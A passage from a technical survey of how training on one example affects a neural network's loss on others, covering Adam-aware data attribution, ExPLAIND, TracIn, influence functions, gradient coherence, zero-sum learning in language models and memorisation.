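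½η² g_Aᵀ H_B (sum of the gradients in the batch)

which splits the interaction between any two examples equally. If the batch contains many near-copies of A, this term is large and reduces the credit that each copy gets.

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, changes the formula more. It keeps two running averages, one of the batch gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

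and then updates the parameters by

θ′ = θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

All the operations work on each parameter separately. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The average m is the momentum. With β₁ = 0.9, a common setting, 10% of A's gradient enters the step that uses A, 9% enters the next step, and after ten steps the optimiser has used about 65% of it. Most of A's effect on B therefore occurs during steps on other examples. Calculating this later effect requires multiplying A's gradient from the original step by B's gradient at each later step.

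Adam divides each parameter's step by √v̂, so parameters whose gradients are typically small take relatively longer steps. If this divisor, D, were fixed, the estimate would become −η Σ g_A,i g_B,i / D_i, which is still symmetric in A and B. But D includes the current step's gradient, so the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so each parameter moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss, however large or small its gradient. Let g_A = (3, −1) and g_B = (1, 2). Their dot product is 1, so a plain gradient step on either example lowers the other's loss by about η. Adam's first step on A moves the parameters by −η(1, −1), which raises B's loss by η. Its first step on B moves them by −η(1, 1), which lowers A's loss by 2η.

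This asymmetry weakens later in training, when v̂ averages over many batches and one example barely changes it. The asymmetry from momentum remains because momentum pairs an old gradient of one example with newer gradients of the other.

The last part of the update, ηλθ, is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It adds −ηλ θ·g_B to the change in B's loss whichever example the step uses, even one with zero gradient. In the two-layer example, θ·g_B is −4. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, weight decay raises B's loss by 0.004, while a plain gradient step on A lowers it by about 0.03.

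### Using gradient-descent values for Adam

Many attribution methods ignore these corrections and score examples as if the network had been trained with plain gradient descent. Ding and colleagues tested this shortcut for In-Run Data Shapley. Within one run trained with Adam, they measured how much each example changed the validation loss in an explicit Adam step and compared these changes with the calculated Shapley values. The correlation was above 0.99 for values that accounted for Adam and 0.84 for values that assumed plain gradient descent, though the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 0.74.

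The abstract gives a much lower figure, 0.11, for the gradient-descent values. It appears to come from comparing two separate runs, one with Adam and one with gradient descent. The two runs pass through different parameters, so their values would differ even if both sets were exact. Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, and found almost no correlation (0.06) between the values under the two optimisers. An example's value therefore depends on the optimiser, but 0.84 better measures how much accuracy the shortcut loses in a single step.

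The accuracy lost by assuming gradient descent for a model trained with Adam varies a great deal. Ding and colleagues trained a small language model on about 1,000 texts and searched for the source of a passage that repeated one of them word for word. The true source's average rank was 166 with values that assumed gradient descent and 3.4 with values that accounted for Adam. Wang and colleagues also used gradient-descent values, on a GPT-2 trained with AdamW, but in the same kind of test the true source ranked first among about 320,000 texts. The optimiser mismatch therefore can't fully explain the poor result in the smaller experiment.

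Other work also supports correcting for Adam. *OptiSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, reports that LESS, a 2024 method for selecting instruction-tuning examples, consistently did better with Adam-aware scores when Adam trained the model. But the correction makes scoring less convenient. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, has to calculate the scores during training because they depend on the optimiser's running averages at the step that used the example. It also has to rescale each gradient before compressing it, because the usual compression mixes the parameters together.

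### ExPLAIND: an exact account of each step

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, remove the curvature error and include the AdamW corrections in one formula. They start from the reason that the estimate fails for long steps, which is that B's gradient changes along the way. Draw a straight line from the old parameters θ to the new ones, θ + Δ, and average B's gradient over all the points on it:

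ḡ_B = ∫₀¹ g_B(θ + tΔ) dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, ḡ_B·Δ is the exact change in B's loss. In the two-layer example with η = 1, the slope of B's loss along the path is −3 at the start and +15 at the end, and its average over the path is +4, which equals the true change in B's loss.

The next stage is to divide up Δ. AdamW's momentum is a weighted sum of past batch gradients, and each batch gradient is a weighted sum of per-example gradients. Writing out both sums gives every training example k its own share u_k of the step, which consists of its gradients so far, weighted by momentum and divided by √v̂ + ε. What remains is weight decay. The change in B's loss over one step is then

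−Σ_k ḡ_B·u_k − ηλ ḡ_B·θ

Summing this over all the steps gives the total change during training, with no error term. The main theorem covers the network's output, and a corollary extends the result to the loss and the network's internal activations.

Momentum has no separate term here because each past gradient is credited to the example that produced it, which requires a record of every step. When researchers have only occasional checkpoints, they can't trace the momentum back to individual examples, and the formula has three terms, for the current batch, the stored momentum and weight decay.

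Neither version splits AdamW's divisor √v̂ among the training examples. The divisor depends on the squared gradients of all the batches, and ExPLAIND treats it as given. Removing A from a batch would also change the divisor for every other example, so A's share of the exact sum does not equal how much the result would differ without A.

To check the formula, Eichin, Du and colleagues rebuilt the predictions of three small networks from the initial network and the sum of all the contributions. They had to approximate the average along each path by sampling points on it. With 10 points per step, the rebuilt predictions agreed with the trained network on 99.7% of the images for a cat-and-dog classifier and 99.8% for a handwritten-digit classifier, but on only 74.8% of the examples for a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. With 100 points, the agreement was 100% for all three. The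 loss on the transformer's examples evidently curves too much within single steps for 10 points to approximate the average well.

They also applied the method to 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They did not have the original data, so they took one new training step from each checkpoint on a freshly sampled batch. The average change in loss from the batch was −6.05 × 10⁻⁴, and the decomposition reproduced it with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸. This confirms that the method works for single steps of a large model, although this test doesn't reconstruct the original training run. The momentum part alternately raised and lowered the loss on the test batch from one checkpoint to the next.

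The full set of contributions has one number for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output, which is too many to store except for the smallest networks. Training and retraining the small models took less than 5 hours on part of one GPU, while a full set of ExPLAIND calculations took about 20 hours on a larger one. Two shortcuts reduce the computation. Anyone who needs only each parameter's total can add up the examples' gradients before multiplying. The other shortcut is to skip training steps. On the digit classifier, leaving out the 40% of steps that changed the held-out loss least gave nearly the same predictions. For EuroLLM, decomposing the loss change on an unseen batch took about 15 minutes on a single GPU.

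### Adding up the steps

TracIn was an early practical version of such a sum. Recording every step is expensive, so Pruthi and colleagues used checkpoints that training software saves anyway, and approximated A's total influence on B by

Σ over checkpoints i of η_i g_A(θ_i)·g_B(θ_i)

This approximation treats each example as if the optimiser had used it once between one checkpoint and the next, at the later checkpoint's parameters. The choice of checkpoints matters because losses are low and gradients small near the end of training, so the final checkpoint contains little information. In their tests on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step sum better than the final one did.

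The same sum gives another way to describe a trained network. A kernel machine is a model that predicts by comparing a new input with each stored training example and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by a weight. As *ExPLAIND* recounts, Domingos argued in 2020 that every network trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, and Bell and colleagues turned this into an exact equivalence in 2023. The similarity between two inputs is their tangent kernel, added up along the path that the parameters took. For plain gradient descent with very small steps, the prediction for a new input x is

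f_final(x) = f_initial(x) − Σ_k ∫ L′_k K(x, x_k) dt

where the integral runs over training time, measured by the accumulated learning rate. Two inputs count as similar if the network treated them as similar while it was learning, even if the final network does not.

The trained network is a kernel machine only in a loose sense. An ordinary kernel machine has one fixed weight for each training example. Here the loss derivative L′_k changes as the network fits the example, so it can't be moved outside the integral, and the example's weight depends on the new input it is compared with. The weights are fixed if the derivative is constant, which happens when the network's outputs are log-probabilities and the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class. For real steps, the formula also averages the gradient of the new input over each step but takes the gradient of the training example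 at the start. A strict kernel is symmetric in its two inputs, and making this one symmetric takes an extra construction.

Loss Change Allocation, which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides the change in loss among the parameters instead of the training examples. Each parameter's share is the change in its value multiplied by the average slope of the loss with respect to it along the path. For the step on A with η = 0.1, the shares of the change in B's loss are −0.1733 for the first top-layer weight, v₁, −0.1773 for W₁₁, which connects B's first input to the first hidden unit, and +0.0886 for W₁₂, which connects B's second input to the same unit. The other three weights have shares of zero because they connect to a unit that is off for B. The shares add up to −0.2620, the exact change. W₁₂'s positive share means that its movement raised B's loss, even though the step as a whole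 lowered it.

Lan and colleagues approximated how much each parameter contributed to the change in loss, and didn't trace each parameter's movement back to training examples. ExPLAIND divides the change by both parameter and training example, so it can be used to measure how much one example helped another through one layer. For EuroLLM, Eichin, Du and colleagues divided the change only by parameter. Until about step 60,000, most of the fall in loss came through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. After that, the attention layers, which combine information between tokens, contributed more.

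### Do the sums predict retraining?

Many people who ask about an example's influence want to know what the network would be like without it. The sum over steps measures something different, as a small case shows. The network has a single weight w, which starts at zero, and it outputs w for every input. The training set has two identical examples, A and A′, with target 1, and B also has target 1. With the squared loss and a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the distance between w and 1.

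Suppose the steps alternate between A and A′, starting with A. B's loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The steps on A account for 0.4 of this, mostly because A went first, and the steps on A′ account for 0.1. These contributions add up exactly to the total drop. But if we train on A′ alone, w still reaches 1 and B's loss still falls to 0.

Pruthi and colleagues used duplicates of this kind to argue that leaving out one example is the wrong test, because it makes each copy appear unimportant even though the network depends on having at least one. Their argument is reasonable for explaining how a network learned something, but it doesn't help someone decide whether deleting an example will remove what the network learned from it.

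Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, derived the part that the sum leaves out, which is A's effect on the starting point of every later step. Let d be the rate at which the parameters change as A's weight in the training loss increases. For gradient descent, each step updates it by

d ← d − ηHd − η g_A

where H is the Hessian of the training loss and the last term applies only when the step uses A. TracIn keeps the last term and drops ηHd. In the one-weight network H is 1 and η is 0.5, so each later step halves the effect of any earlier change. Ten steps later, less than a thousandth of it is left.

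A deviation can also grow. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, H is negative there and each step magnifies d. In one of their image classifiers, the most negative curvature was about −5. At a learning rate of 0.1, that would multiply a deviation by 1.5 at each step for as long as the curvature lasted. Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between two runs has an upper limit that grows exponentially with the accumulated learning rate. In experiments with image classifiers and the language model BERT, influence estimates became less accurate the longer training continued, even when training involved no randomness. They concluded that such estimates can predict the result of a limited number of further steps, but not of retraining in general. They therefore used a few extra steps on influential examples to correct models' wrong predictions.

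Influence functions try to reach the retrained network directly. Instead of following the steps, they assume that training has found a minimum of the average loss over N examples and calculate how that minimum moves when A leaves. The predicted change in B's loss is

(1/N) g_Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_A

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared this prediction with actual retraining. The correlation was 0.999 for logistic regression, a linear model whose loss has a single minimum, but 0.032 for a network with two hidden layers.

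"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" traces the mismatch between influence function estimates and the effect of retraining to five causes, and finds that three matter most. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one near the original parameters. Practical calculations add a term that keeps the parameters close to their original values. And researchers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer. Treating the network as linear and inverting the Hessian approximately caused much smaller errors.

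Bae and colleagues then defined a procedure whose result influence functions do approximate. It starts from the trained network and raises its loss on A, while penalising any change in its other predictions or its parameters. On five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between influence functions and the result of this procedure was between 0.81 and 0.99, compared with −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch. They removed only 20 examples for each network, one at a time, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap between the two ranges is wide. Schioppa and colleagues objected that this analysis assumes a convex loss (one that never curves downwards), which real networks don't have, though they accept the findings where the assumption holds.

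Even an exact sum over training steps can predict the results of retraining poorly. Eichin, Du and colleagues retrained their cats-and-dogs classifier on random halves of the data and tested whether the summed ExPLAIND scores of the included examples predicted the new outputs. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK, another attribution method. On handwritten digits, TRAK did best except when they removed only a thousandth of the data, in which case ExPLAIND did best. They point out that the scores describe one run, while this test measures the average outcome of many.

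The most detailed recent measurements come from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They measured the effect of removing an example from a single step and replaying the rest of the run with the same batches, which is an easier target than full retraining. Their baseline follows the resulting deviation through the later steps as Schioppa's formula does, assuming plain gradient descent. They also derived a version that accounts for AdamW's momentum and rescaling. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the true effect, which is 1 when the method ranks the examples perfectly.

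| Network, trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (convolutional) | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Digit classifier (convolutional) | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

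Matching the estimate to the optimiser used in training roughly doubles its correlation for the language models. A lower learning rate also makes the estimate more accurate, because each step adds less curvature error. For examples used near the end of training, the AdamW version ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate, but it was less accurate for earlier examples because errors built up over the remaining steps.

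These results favour short forecasts. Deng and colleagues used their scores to choose training data during a run, predicting each candidate example's effect a set number of steps ahead. On handwritten digits, the best forecast length was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Looking a few steps ahead worked at least as well as scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining on the best examples. They did not test models with more than one billion parameters, or methods that avoid the first-order approximation.

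## When does learning one example help with others?

Training on one example helps with another when their gradients have a positive dot product. Researchers have found that similar examples usually meet this condition for much of training. According to one influential argument, this agreement between gradients is why neural networks generalise, but the evidence for that is mixed.

### Stiffness

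Fort and colleagues averaged two quantities over many pairs of examples. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the dot product of the two examples' gradients. It is +1 if a small step on either example always lowers the other's loss and −1 if it always raises it. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between the gradients. Neither depends on the lengths of the gradients, so both can stay high while the changes in loss become tiny.

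Researchers trained fully connected and convolutional networks on four image datasets, froze the weights at several points during training, and computed gradients for a fixed set of images. The results were very similar for pairs of training images, pairs of held-out images, and pairs with one of each.

At the start of training, a step on one image lowered the loss on other images of the same class but had no consistent effect on other classes. Fort and colleagues suggest that the network was learning crude features that a class shares, such as overall brightness. As training went on, stiffness within classes stayed high and stiffness between classes rose. Once the network began to overfit, improving on its training images while getting worse on held-out ones, both fell towards zero, so that eventually a step on one image did not consistently help even with other training images of its own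 class.

The pattern also reflected categories that were not in the labels. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and the classes are arranged in groups of five related ones. A network trained only on the 100 class labels was stiffer between classes in the same group than between unrelated classes. A weaker pattern separated living things from objects.

Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Stiffness within classes again started high and fell towards zero, but stiffness between classes started negative and rose towards zero. The small number of classes may explain part of this difference. If a classifier begins by giving K classes equal probability, the last-layer error vectors of two examples from different classes have a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.11 for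 ten.

Within a class, stiffness fell as the distance between two images grew. Fort and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relation and called the distance at which the line reached zero the dynamical critical length. This length shrank during training, so each step helped with a smaller neighbourhood of images. It was also shorter at higher learning rates, even among networks with the same training loss. Those networks were equally accurate, so a shorter critical length doesn't by itself mean worse generalisation.

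### Local elasticity

Stiffness depends on the labels as well as on how the network treats the two inputs. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, removed the second example's label by measuring outputs instead of losses. After a step on A, they divided the change in the output on B by the change in the output on A:

|change in f(x_B)| / |change in f(x_A)| ≈ |K(A,B)| / K(A,A)

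The right-hand side is the size of the ratio that Charpiat and colleagues derived. He and Su call a network locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar inputs and falls gradually as the inputs become less alike.

In a linear model, a gradient step on one example can change the output at a distant input more than at the example itself. For a model with one input and a bias, the ratio of the change at x_B to the change at x_A is |x_A x_B + 1| / (x_A² + 1), so a step at x_A = 1 changes the output at x_B = 10 by 5.5 times as much as the output at x_A. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer and random weights, this ratio is multiplied by the share of A's active units that are also active for B. Distant inputs tend to activate different units, which limits the effect. On two synthetic datasets, the correlation between distance and the ratio was −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks, compared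 with −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size.

He and Su tested the idea on real images. They trained networks to tell a group of two classes from other classes, using labels that did not distinguish the two classes within the group. They then used the ratio, or a direct estimate of K, to separate those two classes. For handwritten 5s and 9s, the ratio sorted 89.3% of the images correctly, compared with 56.3% for standard clustering of the pixels. But for 3s and 5s, the ratio did no better than chance, at 50.3%, compared with 69.0% for pixel clustering. The best result on CIFAR-10 was 63.0%, and a small residual network showed little sign of local elasticity, so it seems to vary with the network and the data.

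He and Su suggest that local elasticity could explain both memorisation and generalisation, though they acknowledge that their discussion "lacks rigor". A network that responds locally can fit one label without disturbing most of the others, and a gradual response keeps its outputs smooth. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) cites later work that derives good generalisation from local elasticity, but Fort and colleagues found that the neighbourhood helped by each step shrinks as a network approaches overfitting. The two findings are compatible if generalisation is best at some intermediate range. A perfectly local network, in which each step affected only its own example, would learn nothing about new inputs.

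### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, offered an explanation of generalisation based on how gradients add up. Suppose that the gradient of each of two examples has two orthogonal parts of equal length, a private part (p_A or p_B) and a part c that is the same for both. The sum of the gradients is

g_A + g_B = p_A + 2c + p_B

The step moves the parameters twice as far along the shared direction c as along either private direction. If a hundred examples share c, the step moves them a hundred times as far along c as along any private direction. Training therefore favours changes that lower the loss on many examples at once, even though the update rule has no term that selects for them.

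Chatterjee connects this to generalisation through stability. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model, and stable algorithms generalise. Removing one example eliminates any gradient direction that only it supports but barely affects one shared by a hundred examples.

Chatterjee and Zielinski compare two toy datasets, "real" and "random". The examples in the "real" dataset share a feature, and training on them gives the shared weight a value of 0.8 and each private weight 0.2. If we remove one example and retrain, the shared weight becomes 0.75, so the model still produces 75% of the missing example's target. The same test on the "random" dataset produces 0% of the target.

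Chatterjee and Zielinski measure the agreement among m gradients with a quantity they call coherence:

α = ‖average gradient‖² / average of ‖g_i‖²

Multiplying α by m gives the number of examples that an average example helps, including itself. In the real dataset, the average gradient has squared length 1.25 and each example's gradient has squared length 2, so mα = 4 × 1.25/2 = 2.5. The example itself contributes 1 to this total, and each of the other three contributes 0.5. In the random dataset, each example helps only itself, so mα = 1.

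They then replace the average gradient with the median of the four gradients, taken separately for each weight. On a private weight, three of the four examples have a derivative of zero, so the median is zero. On the shared weight, all four derivatives agree.

| | Real | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that each example helps (mα) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Share of a training example's target produced after training | 100% | 100% |
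| The same, if that example is left out of training | 75% | 0% |
| Share of a held-out example's target after training with the median | 100% | 0% |

With the median, the model generalises perfectly on the real data and learns nothing at all from the random data, including the training examples.

Depth strengthens the preference for shared features. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight with a product of two weights and started all of them at 0.01. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so larger products grow faster. With very small steps, the shared factors grow exponentially at four times the rate of the private ones. By the time the shared factors have grown about a hundredfold, the private factors have grown only about threefold, so the shared product is roughly 0.999 and the private product roughly 0.001. The model then produces 99.9% of the held-out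 target instead of 80%. This depends on small initial weights, and the model can memorise instead if the weights on the private features start large enough.

### Suppressing weakly shared directions

Chatterjee and Zielinski looked for this difference in a large network by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and on a version with every image replaced by random pixels. The network fitted both datasets almost perfectly. On a sample of 50,000 real images, the number of examples that each example helped rose from about 1 to about 40, stayed around 20 during most of the drop in loss, and then returned to about 1. On the random images, this number usually stayed below 5.

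Chatterjee tested the argument with wrong labels, which should make the gradients of similar images point in conflicting directions. A network trained on partly mislabelled digits learned the correctly labelled ones first, as predicted. A direct comparison of gradients, using a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights, gave weaker support. Chatterjee describes the difference between correct and wrong labels as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

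A stronger test is to change the training method. For each parameter, Chatterjee took the derivatives for all 100 examples in a batch and clipped the c largest and c smallest, pulling them in towards the rest. This weakens any direction that only a few examples support. With a quarter of the labels shuffled, about 77.5% were still correct. When c was 2 or more, training accuracy never exceeded that share, so the network mostly did not memorise the wrong labels. Stronger clipping slowed overfitting more, but it could also stop the network from fitting correct labels, and in some runs both training and test accuracy eventually fell.

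Clipping needs a separate gradient for every example, which is impractical for ImageNet. Chatterjee and Zielinski instead computed the average gradient of each of three groups of 256 images and, for each parameter, used the median of the three. They compared this with using the mean of the three. The table gives the gap between training and test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training images replaced by noise | Gap with the average | Gap with the median |
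|---|---|---|
| None | 47.15 | 43.34 |
| Half | 77.13 | 25.90 |

When half the images were replaced with noise, the median method learned the real images but not the noise. It learned nothing when all the images were replaced.

The large drop in the second row happened almost entirely because the network stopped fitting noise. It got little or no better at classifying new images. Ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy, so its test accuracy was about 23%. The median method's training accuracy stayed below 50%, so its test accuracy was below about 24%. On the clean data, test accuracy improved from about 53% to at most 57%, but a gap of 43 points remained. Either most overfitting on real images does not come from weakly shared directions, or a median over groups of 256 is too coarse to remove them.

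These methods also suppress long gradients, whether or not other examples share their direction. A mislabelled image has a high loss once the network has learned its true class, so its loss derivative is large and clipping would affect it strongly. But one experiment suggests that shared direction also matters. Chatterjee and Zielinski separated ImageNet images that a network reliably learned early from those it learned late. The early group had higher coherence and generalised better. When they trained a network on a single image, however, images from both groups took about the same number of steps to fit, so the early images were easier to learn only when the network trained on many similar images as well.

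### Does alignment cause generalisation?

The suppression experiments show that networks need weakly shared directions to fit noise, but not that alignment determines how well a network generalises on ordinary data.

One difficulty is that alignment falls as training converges, whatever the network has learned. When the average gradient over a training set reaches zero, its squared length is also zero. That squared length contains every pairwise dot product, including each gradient with itself, so

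Σ over pairs i ≠ j of g_i·g_j = −Σ_i ‖g_i‖²

The dot products between the gradients of different training examples must then be slightly negative on average, whether the network generalises well or has memorised everything. This may account for part of the drop in stiffness during overfitting. Chatterjee and Zielinski saw coherence rise and fall on both real and random data, and they attribute the pattern to optimisation rather than generalisation.

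High gradient alignment can also accompany memorisation. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on images of random pixels, each example helped about 40 others at the peak, as many as for ResNet-50 on real images. The gradients were close to orthogonal in the first layer but well aligned in the upper layers, because once the first layer has converted each noise image into features that match its label, the layers above can treat all the images the same way. A measure over the whole network averages the low and high alignment, which hides the memorisation. They conclude that alignment at a hidden layer cannot by itself distinguish a memorising feature from one that generalises.

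Chatterjee and Zielinski's theorem linking coherence to generalisation doesn't settle the matter either, because its bound is nearly the same for real images and for noise. The theorem bounds the expected gap between training and test loss, and the bound depends on alignment, α, through a factor of √(2(1 − α)) for each step. For ResNet-50, helping 40 of 50,000 examples, as with real images, gives α = 0.0008 and a factor of 1.4136, while helping 5, as with noise, gives α = 0.0001 and a factor of 1.4141. They call the bound "extremely loose" and note that a network with low coherence can still generalise if it has enough training data or trains only briefly.

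The evidence supports a narrower version of the argument. Alignment while the loss is falling shows that the network is currently learning something that many examples share. Alignment at the end of training is not very informative, and neither measurement shows whether the shared feature will work on new data. Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training set, which a single late measurement could easily miss.

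### Zero-sum learning in language models

Language models show what happens when gains on some examples cancel against losses on others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that the loss fell quickly at first, then slowed abruptly after about 5,000 steps. There are two possible reasons for such a slowdown. The changes in loss on individual tokens may have become smaller, or they may have begun to cancel. If Δℓ_i is the change for token i, the degree of cancellation is

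D = 1 − |Σ_i Δℓ_i| / Σ_i |Δℓ_i|

If the improvements add up to 52.5 and the deteriorations to 47.5, the net gain is 5 out of a total movement of 100, and D is 0.95. The overall change in loss is exactly the average size of the token changes multiplied by 1 − D. During the slowdown, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduced progress by a factor of 1.5, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduced it by a further factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues call this near-cancellation zero-sum learning.

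They traced the cancellation to opposed gradients. The first-order estimate was reliable enough to show this, because its correlation with the actual changes in token loss was close to 1 after the slowdown. The loss also curved less sharply then, which is evidence against overshooting as the cause. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, had described a related conflict between the part of the gradient that raises the correct token's score and the part that lowers the other tokens' scores.

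Some opposition between examples is unavoidable, however good the model is. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time, and a model predicts exactly these probabilities. The error vector is (−0.4, 0.4) when the next word is "tea" and (0.6, −0.6) when it is "coffee". These vectors have a cosine of −1, so a step on either example raises the loss on the other. The gains and losses cancel completely even though the model predicts perfectly, so cancellation doesn't show that a model has memorised its data or stopped generalising. In these experiments there was clearly more to learn, because larger models reached lower losses on the same kind of text.

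Larger models had a lower loss when the slowdown began and improved faster afterwards, even though their gradients were more opposed when averaged over parameters. They also had more parameters on which the tokens mostly agreed, and Mircea and colleagues suggest that these give the model more directions in which many tokens can improve together. Their gradient analysis covers single steps, but the cancellation in loss weakens over longer intervals, so the analysis does not fully link opposed gradients to that cancellation.

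### Room for rare examples

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why larger models have less interference. It analyses a simple network that learns several regression tasks through one shared layer of N units. Each task depends on its own set of features, and a feature's utility is its strength multiplied by how often its task appears. The best possible network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

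Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, while a rare task makes up 1% and has one feature of strength 1. The rare feature's utility is 0.01. The ninth common feature's utility is 0.99/81 = 0.012, and the tenth's is 0.99/100 = 0.0099. A network with nine units therefore uses all of them for the common task, while a network with ten uses the tenth for the rare task.

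In training experiments, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then reintroduced it. Small networks began to learn it but lost most of the gain when training on common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept the gain and built on it, more because of the length of the common-task gradients than their direction. A wide network can fit the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients become too short to overwrite much of what it learned about the rare task. In terms of the earlier split, the loss-derivative term limits the loss of progress on the rare task even if the tangent kernel does not. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and the gradients of different tasks interfered less in those models.

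Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that language models generalise by finding gradients that many examples share, which lead to solutions that work for all of those examples. They report that shared gradients can explain the emergence of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a function. This extends Chatterjee's argument from the whole network to particular mechanisms inside it. As with the earlier work, the decisive test would be to suppress the shared gradients and see whether the circuit still forms.

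### Gradient superposition and model shape

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, use the term gradient superposition differently. Their gradients are derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs, not its parameters. They average the products of these derivatives for every pair of input coordinates and take the overall size of the resulting matrix, F. This size is large when the outputs respond strongly to small input changes and those responses overlap.

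Across 152 combinations of depth and width in language models with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, models with a smaller F generally had a lower test loss (correlation 0.88). Among models of the same size, the correlation was at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upwards, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million.

A small F does not prove that a model has learned shared features. In a separate experiment on reconstructing sparse data, a predictor that ignored its input and always output the training average had an F of zero and a slightly lower loss than the trained network. F also contains no parameter gradients, so it does not measure how training on one example affects another. Sun and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about how sensitive well-shaped models are to their inputs, not about whether aligned parameter gradients cause generalisation.

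### Coherence over time

*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner et al., 2026) studies networks that simulate fluids. Like language models, these networks are autoregressive, which means they predict the next state from earlier ones and then use their own predictions as input. The laws of fluid motion are the same at every moment, so if a network has learned them, training it on one moment should improve its predictions at every moment.

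Amarel and colleagues found little sign of this in two common types of network. Training on one moment affected predictions for nearby moments, but the effect faded quickly as the time difference grew, and it almost vanished between flows with different types of starting conditions. The networks still had low errors when predicting one step ahead on held-out data. Amarel and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned many local rules instead of one general law, which would help explain why long simulations drift away from the truth.

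Their measure may exaggerate the separation. It places the inverse of a matrix, built from the output gradients of a batch, between the two gradients in the dot product. The inverse shrinks the directions that many examples share. On the four training examples of the real toy dataset, the measure is exactly zero for every pair of different examples when the matrix is built from the same four (using a pseudo-inverse, since the matrix has no exact inverse). Yet a plain gradient step on any of them helps all the others. Repeating the fluid measurements with plain dot products would show how much of the decay comes from the networks and how much from the inverse.

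## What do the terms look like when a network memorises?

If the gradients of different examples stay orthogonal throughout training, a network can fit its whole training set without getting any better at predicting unseen examples. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) similarly describes memorisation as fitting directions unrelated to the main signal, though it says verbatim memorisation of text may involve other mechanisms. Networks can also memorise when their gradients are far from orthogonal, if the effects of different steps cancel.

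### Large initial weights in a sine network

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, produced the orthogonal case by varying only the scale of the initial weights in a network's first layer. They trained a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ sin(W₁x), to classify small colour images, and drew the initial entries of W₁ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When σ was small, the network generalised. As σ increased, test accuracy fell to chance while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call extreme memorisation.

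Their explanation starts from the top layer's activation term, sin(W₁x)·sin(W₁x′). For h hidden units, they bound its average over the random initial weights:

|E[sin(W₁x)·sin(W₁x′)]| ≤ h exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2)

The right-hand side is a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that depends only on the distance between the inputs and falls to nearly zero when that distance exceeds a few multiples of 1/σ. If σ is ten times larger, two inputs must be ten times closer to keep the same similarity.

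The exact average is

(h/2)[exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) − exp(−σ²‖x + x′‖²/2)]

The bound therefore holds whenever x·x′ is zero or positive, as it is for raw pixel brightnesses. It fails if x′ is close to −x, because the two sets of sines are then almost exact opposites and the average is about −h/2.

The table applies the exact formula to two inputs of length 10 that are 60° apart, in a very wide network.

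| σ | Cosine between the hidden activations |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 1 | less than 10⁻²¹ |

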